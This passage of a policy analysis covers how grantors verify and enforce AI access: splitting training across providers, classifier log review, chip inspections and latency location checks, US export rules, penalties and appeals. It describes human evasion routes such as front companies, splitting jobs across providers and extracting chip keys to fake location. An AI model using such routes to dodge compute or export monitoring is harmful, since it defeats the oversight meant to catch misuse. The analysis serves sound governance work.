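A provider knows only what customers do on its own machines. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for four days from each of four providers, moving its partly trained model from one to the next. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, the developer uses about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each provider, or 27% of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. No single provider sees the total, which is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over the threshold.

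Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the rate of use as well as the total. In this case the rate exposes the developer, since 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days. Providers also meter the data that enter and leave their clusters, so they might notice a very large file arriving on the first day and leaving on the last.

The developer could avoid both signs by renting 1,000 chips from each of ten providers for 30 days. Each provider would see about 10% of the threshold and an unremarkable number of chips. This used to be impractical because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better distributed training methods could let separate groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. They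 conclude that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Ten providers could find a developer's total compute by comparing their customer lists, as Egan and Heim suggested. But if the developer rented through ten front companies, the lists would show ten seemingly unrelated customers. Adding up the compute therefore works only if the providers identified each customer's real owner at sign-up.

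Some providers also have little reason to check whether a developer's use matches its declaration. Google trains models in its own data centres, Microsoft has had close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has had them to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider and a developer in this position both gain from fast progress, so they have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. A government that relies on providers' figures would have to check these providers more closely than independent ones.

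### Logs and reviewers for hosted models

An AI company that runs its own model can see much more, because it can log which account sent each request, when, and what the model answered. Software called a classifier scores the requests and flags suspicious ones for a human reviewer, who decides whether they fit the customer's approved use.

Reviewers can't read everything that a classifier flags in a mass-market product. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted requests would produce about 5,090 flags, and fewer than 2% would be correct. At three minutes per flag, the company would need about 32 reviewers working full days. It could cut the work by looking first at accounts with many flags, but people can spread their activity across accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic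 reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, so companies also have to look for links between accounts.

Restricted programmes have far fewer users, but their approved users do what classifiers look for. A firm with permission to write exploits will trigger a flag for exploit code every day. To interpret the flag, the reviewer has to know whose network the firm is testing. If the firm's client is a bank and its requests contain internet addresses that belong to a hospital, the reviewer has found a mismatch worth asking about. A careful user would remove the addresses before sending the requests. The log also doesn't show where the user runs an exploit after copying it out of the conversation.

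In April 2026, people Anthropic had never approved used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, so developers also have to check who is using their models. If a log shows that an account with 20 named users has suddenly become active at unusual hours from a new country, the developer can ask the customer who is using it.

Many customers do not want the developer to keep any logs. A law firm may have promised its clients confidentiality, and a bank may worry that an intruder or a court order will expose stored logs. Security testers have an especially good reason to object, since their requests may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in a client's network.

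A developer that deletes conversations immediately can still run classifiers on requests as they arrive and block obviously dangerous ones, but a reviewer can't reread the conversations to check whether the classifier was right. If the developer discovers in June that a customer attacked somebody in March, it will have no conversations to examine. Keeping logs for thirty days wouldn't help in that case either, so the retention period has to allow for how long misuse takes to come to light.

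A partial solution is for the developer to keep only the flagged requests and record just the time and size of the others. Another is to let the customer store the logs while the developer keeps a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that it computes from the text. If the customer altered a log before handing it over, the fingerprint would no longer match. The customer could still refuse to hand over the log, so its contract would have to make refusal a breach. For the most dangerous capabilities, a developer could reasonably insist on keeping the logs itself and accept that some honest customers will go elsewhere.

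None of this works once a customer has its own copy of the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. The grantor would then let the recipient use the weights in a place that the grantor or a third party controls.

### Inspecting chips after delivery

Exported chips are easier to find than copied weights because officials can go and look for them. In an end-use inspection, officials visit the buyer to check whether the chips are where the exporter said they would be and whether the declared user has them. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection could be used immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, but they would need the host country's permission.

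Inspectors can choose serial numbers at random from the exporter's records and ask to see those chips, rather than checking every chip. If a tenth of a large delivery had disappeared, a sample of 30 would very probably include at least one missing chip. This check is hard to cheat because substitutes would have the wrong serial numbers.

The number of inspectors limits how often a government can visit data centres. Suppose 500 foreign data centres hold controlled chips, and each visit takes two inspectors one week, including travel and the report. If an inspector can make 40 visits a year, the government needs 25 inspectors to visit every site once a year. But a buyer that knew visits were annual and had just had one could move chips with little fear of another for months. A smaller team that came without warning might deter more smuggling, as long as it could reach any site quickly.

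The case of Megaspeed suggests that more inspectors would not solve every problem, because the delay came after the government already suspected the company. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, was a major Nvidia customer. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, summarise New York Times reporting that Commerce agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said that it had followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about a year after the handover.

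Nvidia now plans to inspect customers' sites itself after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its staff know the hardware well and can presumably visit more sites than the government can. But Nvidia would be checking customers whose future orders it wants, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants they audited. Officials should repeat some of Nvidia's inspections before relying on the results.

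### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, as a hardware security key does at login, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 400 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

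A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the key, because someone who extracted it could answer from a different machine and fake the location, as Scher and Thiergart explain. Network congestion also slows replies, so one slow reply proves little, and the check needs several servers and repeated attempts.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects measurements and sends them to Nvidia. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also checks cryptographically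 that the hardware is genuine. It supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without that check. Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, how it would verify location during an audit, or what would happen to a customer that refused.

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. The Act was not law as of 4 December 2026, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

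The chip industry's main US trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia belongs to that group, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account, but its November announcement makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible.

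A bigger uncertainty is which method Commerce will choose. According to Newsroom America, the bill as drafted would accept inspections, location signals or company attestations. If Commerce chose attestations, exporters would again be vouching for themselves.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lists "periodic" audits among the acceptable methods but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that a buyer could therefore prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it by specifying unannounced visits in its rules. Rehman adds that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which leaves a long time for smuggling.

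### When the chip stays put and the user changes

A location check would find nothing wrong with a chip that sits in an approved data centre in Malaysia but does all its work for a company in Beijing. Commerce's rule of 19 November requires a licence to supply data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also applies when the use changes later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it begins such a service with chips it already has. Suppliers must tell buyers about this duty, and Commerce expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers.

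The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 1,000 chips in the fine-tuning example would exceed it if the customer were headquartered in China, although the job came to only 2.4% of the EU's threshold. The US rule counts the capacity a customer can use, while the EU counts the operations that go into a model. Capacity is easier to verify because a contract or a bill shows it before the customer has done anything.

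Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if they share work over a network, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. A data centre therefore has to know both who a Chinese customer is and what it is doing with the chips. A video company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. To detect this, the data centre would need the kind of measurements that Heim and colleagues describe, or the right to inspect the customer's code.

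The rule may also face a legal challenge because it departs from Commerce's earlier guidance on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the department thought it needed a new law to act. If a court struck the rule down, data centres would lose a strong reason to find out what their customers do.

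### Proving what a job was

Billing records and power meters show how much computing a customer did. A checker needs stronger methods to confirm that the customer trained the declared model on the declared data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states might run such checks on each other. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and released the paper before peer review.

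The checker first confirms that each declared job was what the developer said it was, and then that no chips were doing anything undeclared. The second check matters because a developer could describe one job truthfully while running another beside it. In the fine-tuning example, the declared job accounts for about 3.5 of 168,000 chip-hours.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
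| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared work | Usable now, if staff know and are willing to speak |
| Interviews | Questioners compare what different staff say | Usable now, but skilled liars may pass |
| Intelligence gathering | Agencies look for hidden sites or false reports | Usable now, but hard for others to verify |
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps signed traces of what it ran | Basic versions are common; resisting a determined state needs research |
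| Network taps | A device records traffic between chips and compares it with the declared job | Needs research |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | A checker reruns part of the job and compares its size with the power used | Needs research and trusted computers |

The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports of chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says Commerce would also have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed the House's approval.

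Rerunning part of a job is probably the most convincing technical method. The developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The checker picks two consecutive snapshots at random, starts from the earlier one, and repeats the training between them with the declared code and data. If the result matches the later snapshot, that stretch of training probably happened as described. The checker then uses power measurements to see whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

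Two honest runs can differ slightly because chips may round numbers in a different order. The checker has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer might try to hide something within them. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data that could fool such tests as an open research problem. The checker also needs computers that both sides trust, since it will handle the developer's model.

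Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but they were more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, where chips must exchange far more. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and nobody would have to read the customer's code. If a customer says it only wants to run a finished model, a grantor could offer it such groups and would then have much less to monitor.

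Both groups of researchers were thinking mainly of governments determined to cheat each other. A cloud provider or public allocator has an easier task because it owns the machines and controls the building. It could already require customers with large awards to keep their snapshots, and it could then rerun one randomly chosen hour of a week-long job, using about 0.6% of the original computing time. A university laboratory using a free public supercomputer might reasonably accept this, but a company would be reluctant to let a provider see its code.

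### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons for that reluctance. A provider may compete with its customers, and a customer's code and data may be worth more than the computing time. Patients whose scans are in the training data also have an interest in privacy. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to customers' content unacceptable in normal circumstances, and add that even some measurements from individual machines could expose details of a customer's data.

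The simplest way to protect customers' privacy is to collect less data. A provider can start with billing records and ask for more only if they conflict with the declaration. It can also report suspected violations to the government without sharing every customer's figures. Baker and colleagues would also limit the strongest methods to customers using thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most researchers and companies.

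Confidential computing is a more ambitious approach. Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a built-in key. The customer can pass this signed fingerprint to the provider, which can then confirm, without seeing the data, that a particular program ran. In principle, a customer could use this to prove that it had run a required safety test or had not trained on a certain dataset.

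The fingerprint only identifies the program, so someone the provider trusts must already have examined the program and established what it does. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. An ordinary company would find the chips much harder to defeat, so the methods may be good enough for checking commercial customers before they can be used to verify treaties.

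Confidential computing can also make monitoring harder, because a customer that uses it without proving anything about its work hides more from the provider than it otherwise would. A provider that offers the feature for very large jobs should therefore require such proof and agree with the customer in advance on which facts it will prove.

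## Refusal, revocation, penalties and appeals

When a customer's use does not match its declaration, the grantor can ask questions, suspend the customer or end its access. The effect depends on what the customer already has.

### What a grantor can take back

| Access | What the grantor can do | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Block the account, usually at once | Answers and code it has copied out |
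| Cloud time | Stop the job and close the account, usually soon | Models and data it has downloaded |
| Delivered chips | Stop later shipments and seek seizure with local help | The chips, unless a government takes them |
| Released weights | Demand deletion and sue known holders | Every copy the grantor can't find |

An AI company can suspend a hosted account on fairly weak evidence, because it can restore the account the next day if the customer turns out to be innocent. A cloud provider can technically stop a job just as quickly, but large customers reserve capacity under contract, so the provider may have to give notice or take legal advice first. A developer that has saved its partly trained model elsewhere can also continue training with another provider.

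Chips are much harder to recover. Under BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement section of the US export regulations, officials can revoke a licence, which stops chips that have not yet left, or issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in controlled US goods. Property seized under the export laws is subject to forfeiture, but US officials can't seize chips in another country's data centre without that country's help. The regulations also forbid anyone who knows of a violation from buying, financing or servicing the goods involved. This may make diverted chips harder to resell or repair, but the chips will still work.

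This difference should determine how much a grantor checks beforehand. Suppose a dishonest recipient does $100,000 of harm a day and the grantor always finds out after 30 days. If the recipient uses a hosted model and the AI company blocks its account a day later, the harm is $3.1 million. If the recipient has chips that it can use for five years, the harm is $182.5 million, about 59 times as much. To keep the expected harm the same, a grantor that accepts one dishonest recipient in 100 for the hosted model could accept only about one in 5,900 for the chips. The real ratio is probably lower, since chips lose value as better ones appear.

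The calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily. An intruder who needs a restricted model for one afternoon to write an exploit will have finished before anyone reads the logs, so blocking the account does little good. Quick revocation justifies lighter checks only against misuse that takes time, such as copying a model by collecting millions of its answers.

A grantor can also grant access in stages. An exporter could ship a tenth of an order and wait for an inspection before sending the rest, and a public allocator could release computing hours month by month. A developer could offer a hosted model to an evaluator who has asked for the weights. Staging reduces the possible loss, but it doesn't replace the initial checks, because an applicant can behave well until the last instalment arrives.

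Revocation can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that with the export-licence order of June 2026, every organisation that had built on Anthropic's models discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off access to an important supplier. When only part of a customer's use looks suspicious, the grantor can suspend one project or ask for more documents before closing the whole account. OpenAI's August 2026 terms for its cyber programme allow such intermediate steps, including new conditions on use.

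### Penalties for false statements

Taking access away leaves a dishonest applicant where it started, apart from what it spent on applying. Making lying worse than not applying requires a further penalty.

| Rule | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August 2026 cyber terms, sections 1, 5 and 6 | False or misleading answers on the form, and changes the customer fails to report | Loss of access without refund, plus legal claims without the contract's usual cap |
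| US export regulations, section 764.2(g) | False or misleading statements to officials, made directly or through someone else, and concealment of material facts | Civil: $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal, if wilful: $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. § 3729 | Knowingly false claims for federal money or property, and false records that support them | $28,619 per violation, plus three times the government's loss |
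| California's SB 53, sections 22757.12 and 22757.15 | Materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about catastrophic risk or about following its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a developer of general-purpose models gives in response to a formal request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

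BIS's *Penalties* gives the civil maximum for export violations, and Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (2025) gives the False Claims Act figure. Both figures are still current because a government shutdown left officials without the price data they needed to adjust penalties for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

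The most expensive sanction in OpenAI's August terms may be the indemnity. If a customer uses its access in breach of the terms and an outsider wins damages from OpenAI, OpenAI can recover those damages and its legal costs from the customer. The liability limits in the customer's main contract don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this clause are exempt. OpenAI can also suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", so it doesn't have to prove an answer was false first.

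The rules differ in how they treat honest mistakes. A developer that sincerely but wrongly declares its test environment isolated would be in breach if it had guaranteed this answer in a contract like OpenAI's. SB 53 protects a developer's statements if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. The European Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an officer who signed without asking anyone could not safely plead ignorance.

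The export regulations cover use plans most extensively. BIS treats every statement as continuing in effect, and whoever made it must report any material change of "fact or intention" in writing as soon as a reasonably prudent person would know of it. For example, if an exporter truthfully tells BIS in March that its buyer will use the chips for online shopping, then learns in June that the buyer plans to rent them to a military laboratory, it must write to BIS again.

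The False Claims Act covers a narrower set of applications, since it concerns requests for federal money or property. It clearly covers a contractor that bills the government after lying about its security, but it is less clear whether it covers a researcher who lies to get free time on a public supercomputer.

### What regulators have actually punished

The largest recent export penalty was for unlawful exports rather than a false statement. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to China, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The equipment went to China from South Korea, and BIS rejected the argument that work done there had made it a foreign product outside US export rules. The exact penalty, $252,500,300, was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law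 allowed, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. BIS also imposed audits and a suspended denial order.

Penalties for false statements alone can be far smaller. Export Law Blog's *Exporter CEO Fined $52k for Alleged Misrepresentations to BIS Agents* describes a case against Mark Vorobik, chief executive of Edco, whom BIS accused of lying to its agents during an investigation. BIS used section 764.2(g), which would also apply to a false statement about who will use a shipment of AI chips.

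The closest case to a false safety attestation concerns ordinary cybersecurity. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The company had reported scoring 104 on compliance with the Defense Department's 110 security requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.

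The government could prove this claim was false because an outsider can recalculate the score that the requirements produce. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate isolation measures". No regulator appears to have concluded a case against a company for lying about an AI safety plan, so the penalties in SB 53 and Article 101 are largely untested. The Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 only since August 2026.

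### When lying pays

An applicant that cares only about money will lie if it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. If *G* is the gain from lying, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, lying does not pay when:

*G* < *p* × *F*

If a developer gains $5 million by lying and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If the grantor raises the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty above $10 million is enough. These figures assume that every developer caught lying pays the penalty. If investigators catch half of all liars but can prove only 40% of those cases, the chance of paying is 20% and the penalty has to exceed $25 million.

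This version of the condition assumes that developers who lie keep what they gained even when caught. If they lose all of it when caught, their expected gain falls to (1 − *p*) × *G*, and the penalty needed falls from $50 million to $45 million at 10% detection and from $10 million to $5 million at 50%. Taking back the gain therefore reduces the fine needed, but it is easier to do with a hosted model than with weights.

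The condition also shows which of the legal maximums are large enough to matter.

| Penalty | Largest gain it outweighs at 10% detection | At 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| $374,474, for one export violation on a small sale | About $37,000 | About $187,000 |
| $1 million, for one violation of SB 53 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| €600 million, under Article 101 for a developer with €20 billion in turnover | €60 million | €300 million |

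A $1 million fine alone would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum under SB 53, from making a false statement that lets it release a model months earlier. The state could count several violations, however, and the company would also lose trust. Penalties that grow with the amount of business involved work better. The maximum penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the sale, so a seller that makes a 20% profit on illegal exports loses money on average if it pays that maximum more than 10% of the time.

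Fines can't deter a shell company, because it can lose only what it owns, however large the fine. If it has $50,000 and a 10% chance of being caught, it expects to lose at most $5,000, far less than a potential gain of $5 million. Banning it from future applications achieves little when its owners can register a new company the following week.

A grantor can deal with this by making someone with more to lose share the risk. It can require a guarantee from the parent company, make named officers personally liable, or take a deposit. With a 50% chance of detection, though, the deposit would have to exceed $10 million to offset the $5 million gain, and few honest start-ups could afford that. It will usually be more practical to refuse access until the grantor knows who owns the company and where its money comes from.

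The condition fails for states because an intelligence service may value a model for reasons that no fine can offset, and its government can pay the fine or ignore it. The officers who planned the deception may never travel to a country that would arrest them. Criminal penalties might still deter the local director or freight agent whose help they need. The US prosecution of a chip smuggler's accomplices and company can show others in that trade that they risk the same. But if a grantor thinks a state might be behind an application, it has to rely on preventing access.

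### Lighter penalties for those who report themselves

An applicant that has made a false statement, or learns that one of its answers was wrong, must decide whether to tell the grantor. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging people who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they could expect if they stayed silent, to encourage confession without making the offence attractive.

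Suppose a lie gains a developer $5 million, the penalty is $60 million, and the chance of detection is 10%. A liar who stays silent faces an expected penalty of $6 million. If the authority charges $5.9 million for a confession, the liar does slightly better by confessing. An applicant that has not yet lied still has no reason to, since lying would gain it $5 million and cost it an expected $5.9 million or more.

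The authority gives up almost nothing in deterrence and no longer has to investigate those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that people who dislike risk are better off with a certain penalty than with a small chance of a ruinous one. A grantor of AI access also benefits from hearing about a false statement early, because it can end the access before the harm grows.

The discount for confessing has to be limited when the lie was deliberate. If confession cost only $1 million in this example, an applicant could lie, gain $5 million, confess and keep $4 million. Applicants who make honest mistakes never weighed a gain against a penalty, so a grantor can forgive those mistakes entirely, as long as it can tell them apart from lies.

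BIS follows much of this reasoning. It counts voluntary disclosure in a company's favour and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against it. To count, the disclosure must reach officials before they have learned of the matter elsewhere and begun an inquiry. This fits the theory, because a confession is worth less once detection is already likely. A company that discovers a significant violation sends a short notice as soon as possible and normally has 180 days to complete a full account. It can report minor violations together once a quarter.

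Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* describes a case in which an exporter's screening system missed a restricted company because of a data entry error. The exporter reported itself and cooperated extensively, and BIS reduced its penalty significantly.

BIS does not guarantee any particular reduction in penalty for disclosure, and it can still refer the case to prosecutors. A company whose managers could go to prison may therefore keep quiet. A disclosure also counts only if senior management authorised it, so an engineer who discovers a lie that managers want to hide has to report it as a whistleblower.

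OpenAI's August terms required customers to report changed answers but promised nothing in return. A customer that discovered in June that its March answers were wrong would have had to admit a material breach to a company that could cut it off without a refund. A cautious lawyer would advise the customer to correct the problem quietly before reporting it, even though OpenAI may well be lenient in practice. OpenAI could change this by promising continued access to customers that correct an innocent error within, say, 14 days of finding it and still qualify on the correct facts.

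### When the grantor makes the mistake

The sanctions described so far are for applicants who are at fault, but in 2026 OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but said it would judge the new applications under its current requirements and did not guarantee that access would be restored.

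OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing access if it no longer knew whether those users had passed a proper check. But users lost access because of OpenAI's error, including any who had followed the rules and were responding to an attack at the time. For the lower-risk work that Daybreak Blue covers, OpenAI could have given users a short deadline to verify again and immediately suspended only accounts that showed signs of misuse. Immediate suspension would be easier to justify for a tier in which a single impostor could do serious damage. OpenAI has not published how many accounts the fault affected or whether anyone misused them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the response was proportionate.

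Users rejected by OpenAI's verification process have little recourse. OpenAI may let them try again, but its support staff cannot override the result, grant access or explain the checks behind it. Trying again is a poor substitute for an appeal, because software that wrongly rejected a genuine passport will probably reject it again. In an appeal, someone who did not make the original decision would review the evidence and judge whether that decision was right.

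OpenAI explains more when users lose access because of their security settings or payment plan. The notice tells them that they no longer qualify, and the eligibility page shows what they have to fix, though they must still reapply. OpenAI is evidently willing to give reasons that wouldn't help an impostor, such as a missing hardware key. An impostor might gain a lot, however, from learning which feature exposed a forged document.

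When BIS, the US export control agency, intends to deny a licence, it must notify the applicant in writing and give its reasons as far as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to respond, and can appeal a final refusal to a senior Commerce Department official within 45 days. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review, so the appeal stays within the department. Still, a second official must review the case, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to rejected applicants.

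### What a fast appeal might look like

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A grantor could adapt the bill's suspension and appeal procedure for urgent revocations, although the bill covers developers' own models, not customers' applications.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order describing the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
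2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on new findings about the facts at that time.
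5. The developer can challenge a final order in court. It can also ask the Secretary at any stage to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The expiry dates are the most useful part of this design, because an official who has to justify a suspension again every 90 days can't forget about it. The weakness is that courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count, so a provisional order of the same length would normally have ended before any judge could consider whether the evidence supported it.

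The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also make this procedure the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this by giving a different reason, such as the danger of military use abroad. The bill may change a good deal before it becomes law, if it ever does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline of a revised version in November but not the full text.

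### Published criteria or official discretion

Applicants can challenge a refusal effectively only if they know what they had to prove. Critics of the US government's testing framework and its trusted-partner list have therefore asked for published rules. De Mooy objects to secret standards, though she accepts that governments may review models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, limit how long a review can take, choose from a fixed set of outcomes and give written reasons. Developers could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

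De Mooy is particularly concerned about the list of organisations with early access, which she says has roughly 100 names. Researchers and small firms can't negotiate for a place as large companies can, and if nobody publishes the conditions, they also can't find out what would qualify them.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* emphasises favouritism. In its hypothetical cases, officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, or hold back a model while a rival in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the June action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. Its argument doesn't depend on proving corruption, because outsiders can't distinguish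 a corrupt decision from a sound one when both the criteria and the reasons are secret.

Officials have good reasons to keep some criteria and details of refusals secret. A dishonest applicant can use published criteria as a list of facts to invent, as GAO's investigators did with the NRC's guidance on radioactive materials. Detailed reasons for a refusal can help even more, because the applicant no longer has to guess which check it failed and can correct that part and reapply.

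Secrecy mainly protects checks that stop working once applicants know about them. For example, a front company that learns which payment patterns look suspicious can avoid them. A grantor can therefore publish what applicants have to establish and what kinds of evidence it accepts, and keep its fraud signals and intelligence sources secret. De Mooy makes a similar point about export controls, which for decades have combined public performance thresholds with classified assessments.

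Officials also need discretion because no list of criteria can cover every deception. A front company may meet every published requirement while an intelligence agency has good evidence that a foreign military controls it. An official bound by the list would have to approve the application. The grantor can avoid this by publishing a general ground for refusal, such as credible evidence of diversion. Officials could use such a broad ground to hide favouritism, so a second official with access to the secret evidence should have to confirm each refusal that relies on it. The applicant would at least learn the ground for refusal and could show that a name match or an ownership record was wrong.

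De Mooy wants a model's release to go ahead by default if the government misses its deadline, which would stop officials from blocking it by doing nothing. But this default could also reward applicants for answering questions slowly to use up the time. The grantor can prevent that by pausing the deadline while it waits for an answer.

Approving an application by default when officials miss a deadline is still too risky if nobody can reverse the approval. A developer can withdraw a hosted model after releasing it, but the release of open weights is permanent, even if strong evidence against it arrives the following week. For open weights and large chip shipments, a missed deadline should send the case to a named senior official, who must decide within a few days and give reasons. For a two-week trial of a hosted defensive tool, the grantor can safely approve access by default.
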